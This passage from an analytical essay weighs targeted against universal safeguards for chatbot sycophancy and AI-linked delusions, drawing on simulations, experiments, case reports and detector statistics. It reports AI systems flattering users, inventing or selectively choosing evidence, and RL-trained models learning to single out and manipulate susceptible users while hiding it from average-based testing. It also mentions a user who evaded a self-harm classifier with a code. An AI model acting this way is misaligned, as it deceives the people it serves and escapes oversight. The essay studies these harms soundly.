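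The autonomy argument is strongest where a safeguard takes away something an adult has chosen. A two-hour daily limit does that, as does a ban on role-play or a chatbot that forgets what its user told it yesterday. The argument is much weaker as a defence of sycophancy. Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was delusional, and he wanted to know. Telling him the truth would have respected his choice better than "Not even remotely crazy" did, without depriving any other adult of anything. Some users may knowingly want flattery, and a company could reasonably offer a setting for it, but that hardly justifies making unearned praise the default.

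Altman's version also depends on knowing who is fragile. PC Gamer called his August statement "incredible" for assuming that an AI can or will be able to tell. OpenAI's conduct that year suggests the objection was fair. By Altman's account, the company restricted ChatGPT for many people who had no mental health problems, and relaxed the restrictions only once it had new tools. If those tools make mistakes, some vulnerable people will go unprotected or some people who are fine will be restricted needlessly.

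### When targeting catches most of the harm

Even perfect detection of a high-risk group might miss most of the harm, because a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose's example was Down's syndrome. The risk per pregnancy is much higher for older mothers, but mothers under 30 had half of the affected babies because so many more of them gave birth. Mothers of 40 and over had only 13%.

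Some papers, including *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, use "prevention paradox" to mean that most of a disease's burden falls on people at low or moderate risk. Others use it for a consequence that Rose also described, that a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering very little to each person who takes part. The first pattern doesn't hold for every disease. Where many cases arise inside the high-risk group, targeting that group can be the more efficient strategy, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out.

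Which situation applies to chatbots depends on two numbers. Let $p$ be the share of users whom a policy flags, and let $R$ be their relative risk, meaning how many times likelier a flagged user is to come to harm than an unflagged one. If an unflagged user's risk is $r$, then out of $N$ users the flagged group produces $NpRr$ cases and everyone else produces $N(1-p)r$. The flagged group's share of all cases is therefore

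$$\frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)}$$

and this is more than half only when

$$R > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

In an invented example, a policy flags 2% of a million users. One in 10,000 unflagged users develops a delusion, and flagged users face 20 times that risk. The 20,000 flagged users produce 40 cases and the other 980,000 produce 98, so about 71% of cases come from people the policy treats as ordinary. Flagged users would account for most cases only if their risk were more than 49 times that of unflagged users.

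| Share of users flagged | Relative risk needed to supply most cases | Flagged users' share of cases if $R$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 17% |
| 2% | 49 | 29% |
| 5% | 19 | 51% |
| 15% | 5.7 | 78% |
| 25% | 3 | 87% |

The bottom rows make targeting look better than it is, because a wider group includes people at milder risk, so $R$ will usually fall as $p$ rises. When a quarter of all users are flagged, the "vulnerable" are also no longer a small minority, and restricting them means restricting one adult in four.

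Some plausible groups fall in the middle of the table. Mental health professionals told *The New York Times* that people prone to delusional thinking are among those most at risk from a chatbot's validation, and that studies put them at 5% to 15% of the population (summarized in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*). A policy that could find all of them would cover most cases if their relative risk were above a threshold between about 6 and 19, which seems achievable. For a policy that relied on diagnosed psychotic disorders, which affect around 1% of people over a lifetime, the relative risk would have to be above 99.

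An $R$ of 99 may be possible. Rose worked mostly on heart disease, where cholesterol is a weak guide to who falls ill. He also noted that the best predictor of a major disease is often an existing minor one, and a previous psychotic episode surely predicts the next episode better than a cholesterol reading predicts a heart attack. But $R$ has to be the relative risk of harm *from the chatbot*. People with schizophrenia have relapses whether or not they use chatbots, and counting all of those as chatbot cases would overstate $R$. Hudon and Stip describe even the prevalence of AI-associated delusions as unknown, so any value of $R$ is a guess for now.

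The answer also depends on the kind of harm. $R$ could be large for psychosis, but there is less reason to expect a diagnosis to matter much for mild harms, such as growing too sure of a weak opinion. If $R$ is close to 1, a policy that flags 2% of users covers about 2% of the harm.

Targeting can still be justified when most cases fall outside the flagged group. Suppose that in the example above a safeguard halves the risk of anyone it applies to. Applied to the flagged users, it prevents 20 cases, or one for every 1,000 people it restricts. Applied to everyone, it prevents 69 cases, but only one for every 14,500 people. If the safeguard is a two-hour limit, restricting that many people to prevent one case looks hard to justify, and Rose himself worried about this problem. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes his followers for forgetting his warning that the ratio of benefit to risk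 is "worrisome" when everybody has to put up with a measure and few gain from it. If the safeguard is a chatbot that tells the truth about a user's mathematics, the ratio hardly matters, because the other 14,499 people lose little or nothing. The choice between strategies therefore depends at least as much on the burden a particular safeguard puts on users as on $R$.

Rose's deeper objection applies to the evidence for concentration itself. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that it was a genetic disease. They would be right about who fell ill but miss the cause. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, so chatbot users may be in a similar position. A study comparing harmed and unharmed users could find that nearly all of the harmed had a predisposition, even if none of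 them would have fallen ill without the flattery. (Unlike the smoking in Rose's example, hours of chatbot use vary a great deal, so researchers can compare different levels of exposure.) Even a strong finding of predisposition would therefore not show that safeguards should target the person instead of the product. Rose did not think that the two strategies usually compete, but he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes that make a disease common.

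### Harm that averages hide

A company that focuses on its whole user population can lower average sycophancy while its chatbot still treats a few people very badly. This is an argument for protecting identified groups first, even if they don't account for most of the harm.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when that earned approval. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

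An overall average can hide frequent manipulation of a small group. If 2% of users were susceptible and a model manipulated them in 80% of their conversations, but never manipulated anyone else, the overall rate would be only 1.6%. A tester who drew 100 users at random would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. A tester who wrote every script in the voice of a well-rested, sceptical adult would never find the problem.

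The experiment is two years old, and the researchers designed its simulated users to be susceptible. It therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way. The incentive also existed outside the laboratory, since OpenAI relied too much on user feedback for the GPT-4o update it withdrew, but this doesn't show that the model singled out fragile users.

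A developer can guard against the danger without identifying real users. It can write test conversations in which the user is sleepless, grandiose or newly bereaved, and report those results separately from the average.

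## The case that a validating chatbot can mislead anyone

In February 2026, two groups of cognitive scientists argued that a chatbot's flattery can lead people to false beliefs even if they have no particular weakness. In their models, a person who weighs evidence perfectly can still become confident of a falsehood if a chatbot selects the evidence to suit her and she doesn't realize it. Targeted safeguards make most sense if only vulnerable users are misled. If spirals of false belief can also start in the way these models describe, screening will always miss some of the people at risk, because they show nothing unusual to detect.

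### One round of conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who talks to a bot about a yes-or-no question, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and the user starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which the simulation draws at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so six times in ten.
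2. The bot privately samples two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks what to say. An impartial bot reports one of the two headlines at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she just stated, and invents a headline if it has to.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief.

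The sycophancy rate, $\pi$, is the probability that the bot takes the sycophantic option in any given round.

Suppose the user says she has doubts about the flu shot, and the bot answers with a report of a severe allergic reaction. In a world where vaccines are dangerous, a given headline would be this alarming with probability 3/5, and in a world where they are safe, with probability 2/5. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio of the two:

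$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{3/5}{2/5} = \frac{3}{2}$$

Odds of 3 to 2 mean she is now 60% sure vaccines are dangerous. A second alarming message would raise that to 69% and a third to 77%, while a reassuring message would cancel out an alarming one.

Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1, within 100 rounds. She passes that threshold once she has received twelve more alarming messages than reassuring ones, which puts her odds at about 130 to 1. Eleven more would give odds of about 86 to 1.

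Her statements then affect what the bot tells her. If $b$ is her current belief in the falsehood, the bot's next message supports the falsehood with probability $\pi b + \tfrac{2}{5}(1-\pi)$. The table shows this for three bots.

| Net messages for the falsehood so far | Her belief in it | Next message supports it: impartial bot | Sycophancy rate 50% | Sycophancy rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
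| 0 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 59% | 77% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 66% | 92% |

An impartial bot's messages always tend to move a user toward the truth. If the bot validates her 50% of the time, a single unlucky message makes the next one equally likely to move her toward the truth or away from it, and after that the conversation tends to move her further away. If it validates her less than one-sixth of the time, the evidence moves her back toward the truth on average, however wrong she has become.

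### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare and came from unlucky headlines. They became more common as the rate rose, and the increase was already significant at 10%. At 100%, half of all users ended up deluded. No real evidence reaches a user at that rate, so her early guesses determine whether she ends up deluded.

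In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50-round conversations and got nearly the same curve. At a rate of 80%, 44.5% of users became deluded, and at 100%, 50.6% did. For a rate of 50%, solving the model by hand gives a user about a 31% chance of becoming deluded in a conversation of unlimited length.

The bot validates users' statements as they come, without steering them toward a particular belief, and by the end some users are sure of the truth and others are sure of the falsehood. To check that the validation matters, and not just the made-up headlines, the researchers also simulated a bot that invents headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals too, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero.

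Real conversations show signs of the same loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits statistical models to the kind of chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted much better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. Because these logs all came from conversations that went wrong, they can't show how often the loop occurs.

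### Truthful bots and wary users

A chatbot that makes nothing up and cites a real source for every claim could still mislead. Chandra and colleagues tested a "factual" sycophant, which must report one of its two real headlines but may choose the one that suits the user. Spirals became less common but still increased with the sycophancy rate. When the user voices the falsehood, at least one of the two headlines supports it 64% of the time, so the bot can usually support her claim without lying. For a bot that always selects in this way, the long-run chance of a spiral works out at about 15%, compared with 50% for one that also makes things up.

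The other remedy is to tell users that the bot may be sycophantic. The "informed" user in the simulations knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its messages, but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and after each message she updates both her view of vaccines and her estimate of that rate.

This greatly reduces her risk of a catastrophic spiral, which stays below 1.5% at every sycophancy rate and below 0.2% in Konigsberg's shorter conversations. Her risk is still significantly higher than with an impartial bot when the rate is between 10% and 50%. At higher rates it falls again, because the bot agrees with her so reliably that she stops believing it. She then learns little from the bot, and her confidence stays near 50%.

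The two remedies work less well together than one might expect. An informed user is more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot that states only facts than with one that lies. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for the user to notice.

Real people who suspect sycophancy probably do worse than this simulated user. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but both continued to spiral. Neither could calculate what a sycophantic bot would have said in each possible world. Some people notice the flattery and don't mind it. One participant in research that Chandra and colleagues cite described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

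### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. They model a user who has seen some initial data $d_0$ and holds beliefs $p(h \mid d_0)$ about which hypothesis $h$ explains it. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her guess and give her an example from the real world, but a sycophantic one gives her an example of what she would see if $h^*$ were true. She treats this example, $d_1$, as independent evidence and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

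Averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might get, her beliefs do not move:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

This is because the examples arrive in exactly the proportions she already expected. If she thinks a hypothesis is 30% likely, she names it 30% of the time and receives an example made to fit it.

Each individual does change her mind, though, because every example favours the guess that produced it. If 100 users each start out giving a false hypothesis a 30% chance and the true one 70%, then after a long enough conversation about 30 of them will be nearly certain of the false hypothesis and about 70 nearly certain of the true one. As a group, they will know no more than they did at the start. An unbiased chatbot would have led almost all 100 to the truth.

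### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 adults recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants typed a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another set of numbers.

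The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. A disconfirming chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule. A third chatbot showed random even numbers regardless of the guess, and a fourth, the default, had no instructions about which examples to give.

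| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet they became slightly more confident. Their results on both measures were similar to those of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The predicted difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming examples was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

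More people also dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. They may have quit because the random examples kept contradicting their guesses, which would leave more successful participants in the sample. Drop-out is unlikely to explain the main result, though. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 24%. Counting the missing ratings as no change would reduce the average fall in confidence from 57 points to about 48.

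A fifth group complicates the link to flattery. Its chatbot was told to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was given no instructions about examples. In this group, 11.8% of users found the rule, which is no worse than the default chatbot's rate and nominally twice as high. The harm in this experiment seems to have come from the choice of examples rather than the praise, so a chatbot with a less enthusiastic tone could mislead people just as much.

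The experiment matters here because its participants were not a vulnerable group. But the median person spent only 5.4 minutes on a puzzle with nothing personal at stake, and a 5-point rise in confidence is far short of a delusion. Participants also had no way to test their own ideas. In Wason's original study, which used a different rule, people proposed their own sets of numbers and could continue after a wrong answer. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that only 6 of the 29 found the rule on their first try, but 21 eventually did. People can therefore mislead themselves without a chatbot, and most of those who first got the rule wrong corrected themselves when they could keep testing.

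### The ideal user's false assumption

The word "ideal" in the title of the paper by Chandra and colleagues describes how the user reasons, not what she believes at the start. In the model, the naive user starts out certain that the bot is impartial and can't come to doubt this, so she can't conclude that it is flattering her, no matter how often it agrees with her.

This assumption accounts for nearly all of the danger. If a user starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of the bots she might be facing, then by Bayes' rule she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over those bots. This is close to the 1% risk that anyone accepts by treating 99% confidence as certainty. The naive user's risk can rise to 50% only because she is wrong about the bot.

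So, by this argument, a chatbot can mislead people who reason correctly, provided they hold a mistaken belief about it. Whether the argument applies to ordinary people depends on how many of them hold that belief, and there is reason to think many do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, whose experiments Batista and Griffiths cite, found that people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

Trusting an agreeable source can even be sensible. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe an older economic model in which a source that confirms expectations looks better informed, because the expected answer is usually correct. In their own model, confirming users' expectations doesn't by itself make a chatbot look more reliable. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable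 does best by making some answers sycophantic. Users are then least likely to discover the bias in the answers where it occurs.

Few real people are as trusting as the naive user, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) model people who expect some flattery and discount it correctly on average. In their model, sycophancy does not distort these people's choices on average.

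### Evidence from outside the chat

The simulated user also has nobody else to ask. Real people have relatives, colleagues and search engines, and *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) notes that they form beliefs by talking to each other as well as to a chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add sources of varying quality to a related model. In their model, the user's belief settles at one extreme or the other and resists small corrections when the bot's tendency to echo the user, multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, passes a threshold. Strong, authentic evidence can still reverse a false belief, but a bot that picks its sources to please the user makes this much harder.

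Outside evidence helps only if the user gives it weight. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how people can start to trust a chatbot over external sources, or dismiss mainstream knowledge as irrelevant compared with what they have worked out with it. Brooks kept his belief despite outside evidence until he asked Gemini about the theory as a neutral hypothetical. In Batista and Griffiths' terms, asking neutrally meant he was no longer telling the chatbot which hypothesis to draw its evidence from.

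The error can also spread to other people. Konigsberg has the simulated user talk for ten rounds with a friend who never used the bot. If the bot was fully sycophantic, the friend ends up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than if it had been impartial. An informed user passes on 85 to 95% as much of this effect as a naive one, even though she is almost never deluded herself. Her own confidence stays near 50% when the bot is fully sycophantic, so the harm to her friend is mostly missing out on a truth they would both have learned from an impartial bot. A safeguard that looks for signs of trouble in the user would still not protect the friend.

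### From possibility to frequency

Chandra and colleagues argue that even small risks matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". But their percentages are shares of simulated conversations, so multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT users would not give the number of real people harmed. The researchers chose the strength of the evidence, the length of the conversation and the user's starting belief arbitrarily, though they aimed for plausible values. They say the overall pattern holds for other values. That is enough for an argument about causes, but not for an estimate of how often harm happens, because the frequency depends on the values chosen.

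The sycophancy rate, $\pi$, is one example. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50 to 70% for leading models, based on 2025 tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures exactly what $\pi$ stands for. If 14.7% is closer to the true value, the long-run chance of a spiral falls from more than 31% to about 6%.

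The starting belief matters even more. A 50% prior suits a question on which the user is undecided, but few people would start out undecided about whether they had discovered mathematics that breaks the world's encryption. At a sycophancy rate of 50%, a user who starts at about 12% has less than a 0.5% chance of being misled in the long run, roughly a seventieth of the chance for a user who starts at 50%. In the model, then, a chatbot can mislead anyone in principle, but it misleads people who already find the false idea plausible far more often. Their higher starting belief is a form of vulnerability, so this result is close to what supporters of targeted safeguards would predict.

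In a real conversation, a chatbot can lead someone to believe a claim they first thought unlikely by taking smaller steps, as ChatGPT did with Brooks. Suppose an outlandish claim breaks down into three steps, and each seems 50% likely to someone who has accepted the one before. That person would start out thinking the whole claim 12.5% likely. Their chance of being led through all three steps is about 3%, roughly seven times the chance of being led there in one jump.

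The simulated belief also differs from a clinical delusion because it is not fixed. This user would return to 50% after as many contrary messages as it took to mislead her, which makes her more like Brooks than like a patient whose conviction survives every contradiction. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they model only how beliefs form, not other features of these cases, such as withdrawal from friends or excessive hours with the chatbot. This kind of reasoning could make an ordinary person confident in a false belief, but something else would have to keep her from abandoning it.

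## The case that vulnerability is a passing state

The simulated user's beliefs are the only thing about her that changes in these models. The third position treats vulnerability as a passing state, because an idea that would strike a real person as absurd in a good week can seem plausible in a bad one. A product can also push people into that state, for instance by keeping them awake.

### Average and vulnerable consumers

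European consumer lawyers were arguing about this before ChatGPT existed. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on an "average consumer", someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". But if a practice is likely to distort the choices only of an identifiable group that is especially susceptible because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could have foreseen this, courts instead judge it by its effect on an average member of that group.

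Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that all of these grounds are traits of the person. The test leaves out external factors, such as how heavily a trader has exposed someone to a practice. Brooks would probably have counted as an average consumer, and the law expects average consumers to look after themselves.

Helberger and colleagues propose the concept of "digital vulnerability". They distinguish dispositional vulnerability, the potential to be harmed, from occurrent vulnerability, which has materialized. For example, someone may be open to harmful influence for a few days after an unpleasant incident at work. Everyone has some dispositional vulnerability, and a digital service can detect when and how each user is most receptive and adapt to exploit this. On this view, vulnerability comes partly from the service's design, its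 lasting relationship with the user and the data it collects.

They wrote mainly about shops and advertising, where sellers have a reason to look for weak moments. A sycophantic chatbot can harm a user in a weak moment without looking for one, because it agrees with her every day. That agreement can do little harm for a year and then become harmful when she stops sleeping.

### The objection that everyone is vulnerable

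Martha Fineman, a legal theorist at Emory University, takes the universal view further. *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) presents vulnerability as "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition", because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on other people and institutions. People differ instead in their resilience, which they get from families, employers, the law and other institutions. In *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not*, Fineman insists that "no individual or group should be considered more or less vulnerable", and she applies this even to children.

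Strictly speaking, Fineman doesn't hold the third position, because she thinks vulnerability never passes and no product can create it. In her view, a chatbot that replaced a user's friends would be wearing down the user's resilience. But under either account, regulators would look at the product and the user's circumstances before the user's personal traits.

The main objection is that a category covering everyone can't be used to set priorities. Helberger and colleagues quote the political theorist Alyson Cole, who complains that the concept of vulnerability has become "so broad as to obscure the needs of specific groups and individuals". If a company has one trained reviewer free, knowing that all its users are vulnerable doesn't help it decide whether to look first at a grieving user who hasn't slept or at someone planning a holiday.

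Helberger and colleagues reply that universal vulnerability does not mean equal risk. Two people can both be open to manipulation, but the one who understands the technology is much less likely to be misled. Fineman (2017), in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, likewise accepts that vulnerability appears differently in different people. Policy can also combine measures for specific groups with measures for all consumers, as the OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) proposes.

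This reply answers the objection but makes the theory harder to apply. Priorities now depend on a user's circumstances, which someone has to be able to observe in time to act.

### The case of Ms. A

The patient who believed she could communicate with her dead brother shows how hard this can be. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe her treatment at the University of California, San Francisco, in *You're Not Crazy*, where they call her Ms. A. They had both her medical history and her chat logs, which reporters rarely have together.

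Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional with diagnoses of depression, generalized anxiety disorder and ADHD. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never had psychosis or mania. The case report mentions a family history of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder but not of psychosis. She had worked with language models and knew how they functioned, though she had never used a chatbot.

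She first tried GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it routine questions, then asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

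Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared completely on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, and asked it for therapy. By then her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep because of a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered after three days in hospital and a return to cariprazine. She told her doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking".

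The patient's diagnoses, bereavement and tendency toward magical thinking were the same throughout. Both episodes began when she was short of sleep and taking a stimulant, which fits the idea that vulnerability is a passing state. The case fits a predisposition almost as well, since her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, after she had stopped her antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues accept that the chatbot's role may therefore have been more coincidental than causal. However, they conclude from the chat logs that in the first episode ChatGPT helped to form the delusions and wasn't only their subject.

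### What OpenAI could have known

The table covers the first episode and assumes that OpenAI had only what Ms. A typed and when she typed it.

| Risk marker or sign | When OpenAI could have known |
|---|---|
| Depression, anxiety, ADHD and her prescriptions | Only if she mentioned them |
| The 36-hour sleep deficit | Only if she mentioned it, because it came before her first chat |
| Her brother's death | When she began asking about him |
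| The second sleepless night | During that night, from the times of her messages |
| Leaning to magical thinking | That night at the earliest, from phrases such as "magical realism energy" |
| Belief that her brother had left a digital self | That night, as it formed |

OpenAI could not see most of the markers that a psychiatrist would ask about first, and the ones it could see are common among healthy people. Bereaved people talk about the dead, and nurses, students and parents of newborns type at three in the morning. Because Ms. A was new to the chatbot, OpenAI also had no record of her normal habits to compare with that night's. The signs together were more telling than any one of them, but the last appeared only hours before she reached hospital.

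A policy for people with past psychosis would have missed her the first time and covered her the second. A policy for anyone with depression or anxiety would have covered her both times, along with a great many adults who will never become psychotic.

### How often clinics see psychosis coming

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to identify people at risk of psychosis before their first episode. Specialist clinics look for the "clinical high-risk" state, which usually means mild psychotic symptoms, brief psychotic symptoms that go away by themselves, or a marked decline in functioning in someone who has a close relative with psychosis.

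These clinics see few future patients before psychosis begins. Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *Only a small proportion of patients with first episode psychosis*, traced 338 people under 38 who had a first episode in two London boroughs. A well-established local clinic had seen only 14 of them (4.1%) while they were still at risk. Another 41 had reached the clinic beforehand or by referral, but were already psychotic at first contact. Talukder, Kougianou and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity of the clinical high-risk and familial high-risk approaches for psychotic disorders*, pooled four samples and estimated that the clinics' approach identifies 6.7% of future patients, with a wide margin of error (1.5 to 15%). Looking for people who have a parent with psychosis identifies about as many (6.5%).

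Defining risk more broadly identifies more of the people who later become ill, but also more who don't. *Annual Research Review* describes a Finnish study in which half of all psychotic and bipolar disorders diagnosed by about age 29 occurred in people who had attended child or adolescent psychiatry services. But only 13% of those who had attended went on to develop such a disorder. Even among people who meet the narrower clinical criteria, 20% develop psychosis within two years and 35% within ten, according to *Preventing psychosis in people at clinical high risk*.

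Patients whom clinics miss can still show warning signs. Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, searched the notes of 1,545 London patients. The same clinic had detected only 119 of them (7.7%) before their first episode, though its staff had given talks in schools, churches, barbershops and betting shops. Among the patients it missed, 85.6% had a psychotic symptom in their notes at least six months before the first episode, almost the same share as among those it detected. However, everyone in the sample had already been in touch with mental health services, and they made up less than a third of all first-episode patients.

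Chatbots could in principle do better than clinics, because they don't have to wait for a referral. How quickly psychosis can develop is a bigger problem. Among the patients in Ajnakina and colleagues' study who had never attended the clinic, 44% became psychotic within a month of the first noticeable change in their behaviour. Brooks's episode lasted less than three weeks, and Ms. A's first episode developed even faster. A system that assessed users every few months would have missed both.

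### Detectors that read conversations

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported on Ms. A, hopes chat logs contain markers that predict a crisis. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a planned study by UCSF and Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their medical records. Companies might use such markers to restrict access or alert a child's parents, but Sarma says they first "need data to establish those decision points".

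Two detectors look for delusional language. The one in *The Dynamics of Delusion* reads each message along with the three before it. It found 80% of the user messages that at least two of three human raters considered delusional, and 67% of its flags were correct. The raters agreed only moderately with each other. The detector in *AI Psychosis* (2026) found 88% of delusion-related Reddit posts, and 94% of its flags were correct. But the researchers assembled equal numbers of delusion-related and other posts, and mostly labelled them by the forum they came from. When two people labelled 100 of the posts by hand, their judgment matched the forum label 80% of the time.

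These precision figures would fall sharply in general use, because precision depends on how common the problem is. Let $p$ be the share of users who have it, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of those users it flags) and $c$ its specificity (the share of everyone else it leaves alone). The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a million users, a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 630 of the 700 who show such signs. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people, so only about 6% of its 10,623 flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.94%.

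A footnote to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Published results for crisis detectors suggest that 99% specificity is realistic on favourable material. The last column below applies the same calculation to those results. It is only an illustration, because these detectors look for crises such as suicide risk, and some of the tests used single messages instead of whole users.

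| Detector and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms right if 0.07% are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 99% | 6% |
| Verily filter, its own simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 8% |
| Verily filter, outside dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| Ash's AI judge, 600 real conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 8% |

The two Verily rows come from *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025). The filter covers psychosis as well as suicide, abuse and other crises. The paper's test was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages were explicit and the harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and diet. A message from a novelist writing in the voice of a deluded narrator would be harder to classify. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for Verily, conclude that false alarms rule out fully automatic use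 and that people must review the alerts.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 6 of 600 random conversations. The AI judge flagged all 6 and 5 others, so 54.5% of its flags were correct. That share was so high partly because suicidal or self-harm content was about 14 times as common on Ash as signs of psychosis are on ChatGPT. With only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Determined or private users can also evade detection. One Ash user devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and a separate safety classifier did not flag the messages when the user later wrote only in the code.

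A targeted safeguard for people like Ms. A would have to find delusions among a general chatbot's ordinary conversations, and none of these tests measures how well a detector does that.

### Cheap and costly responses

How much false alarms matter depends on the response to an alarm. The illustration has about 16 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile overall if it helps a correctly flagged user more than 16 times as much as it harms a wrongly flagged one.

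The break prompts and sleep nudges that Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest could easily pass this test, even if they seldom work. So could a switch to a more careful model. Locking an account or contacting a relative is much harder to justify, because a wrongly flagged user might lose access to her work or have to explain to her brother why a company thinks she is deluded. An adult whom OpenAI's age prediction mistakes for a minor can correct the error by showing identification, but a user wrongly flagged as deluded has no equivalent proof to offer.

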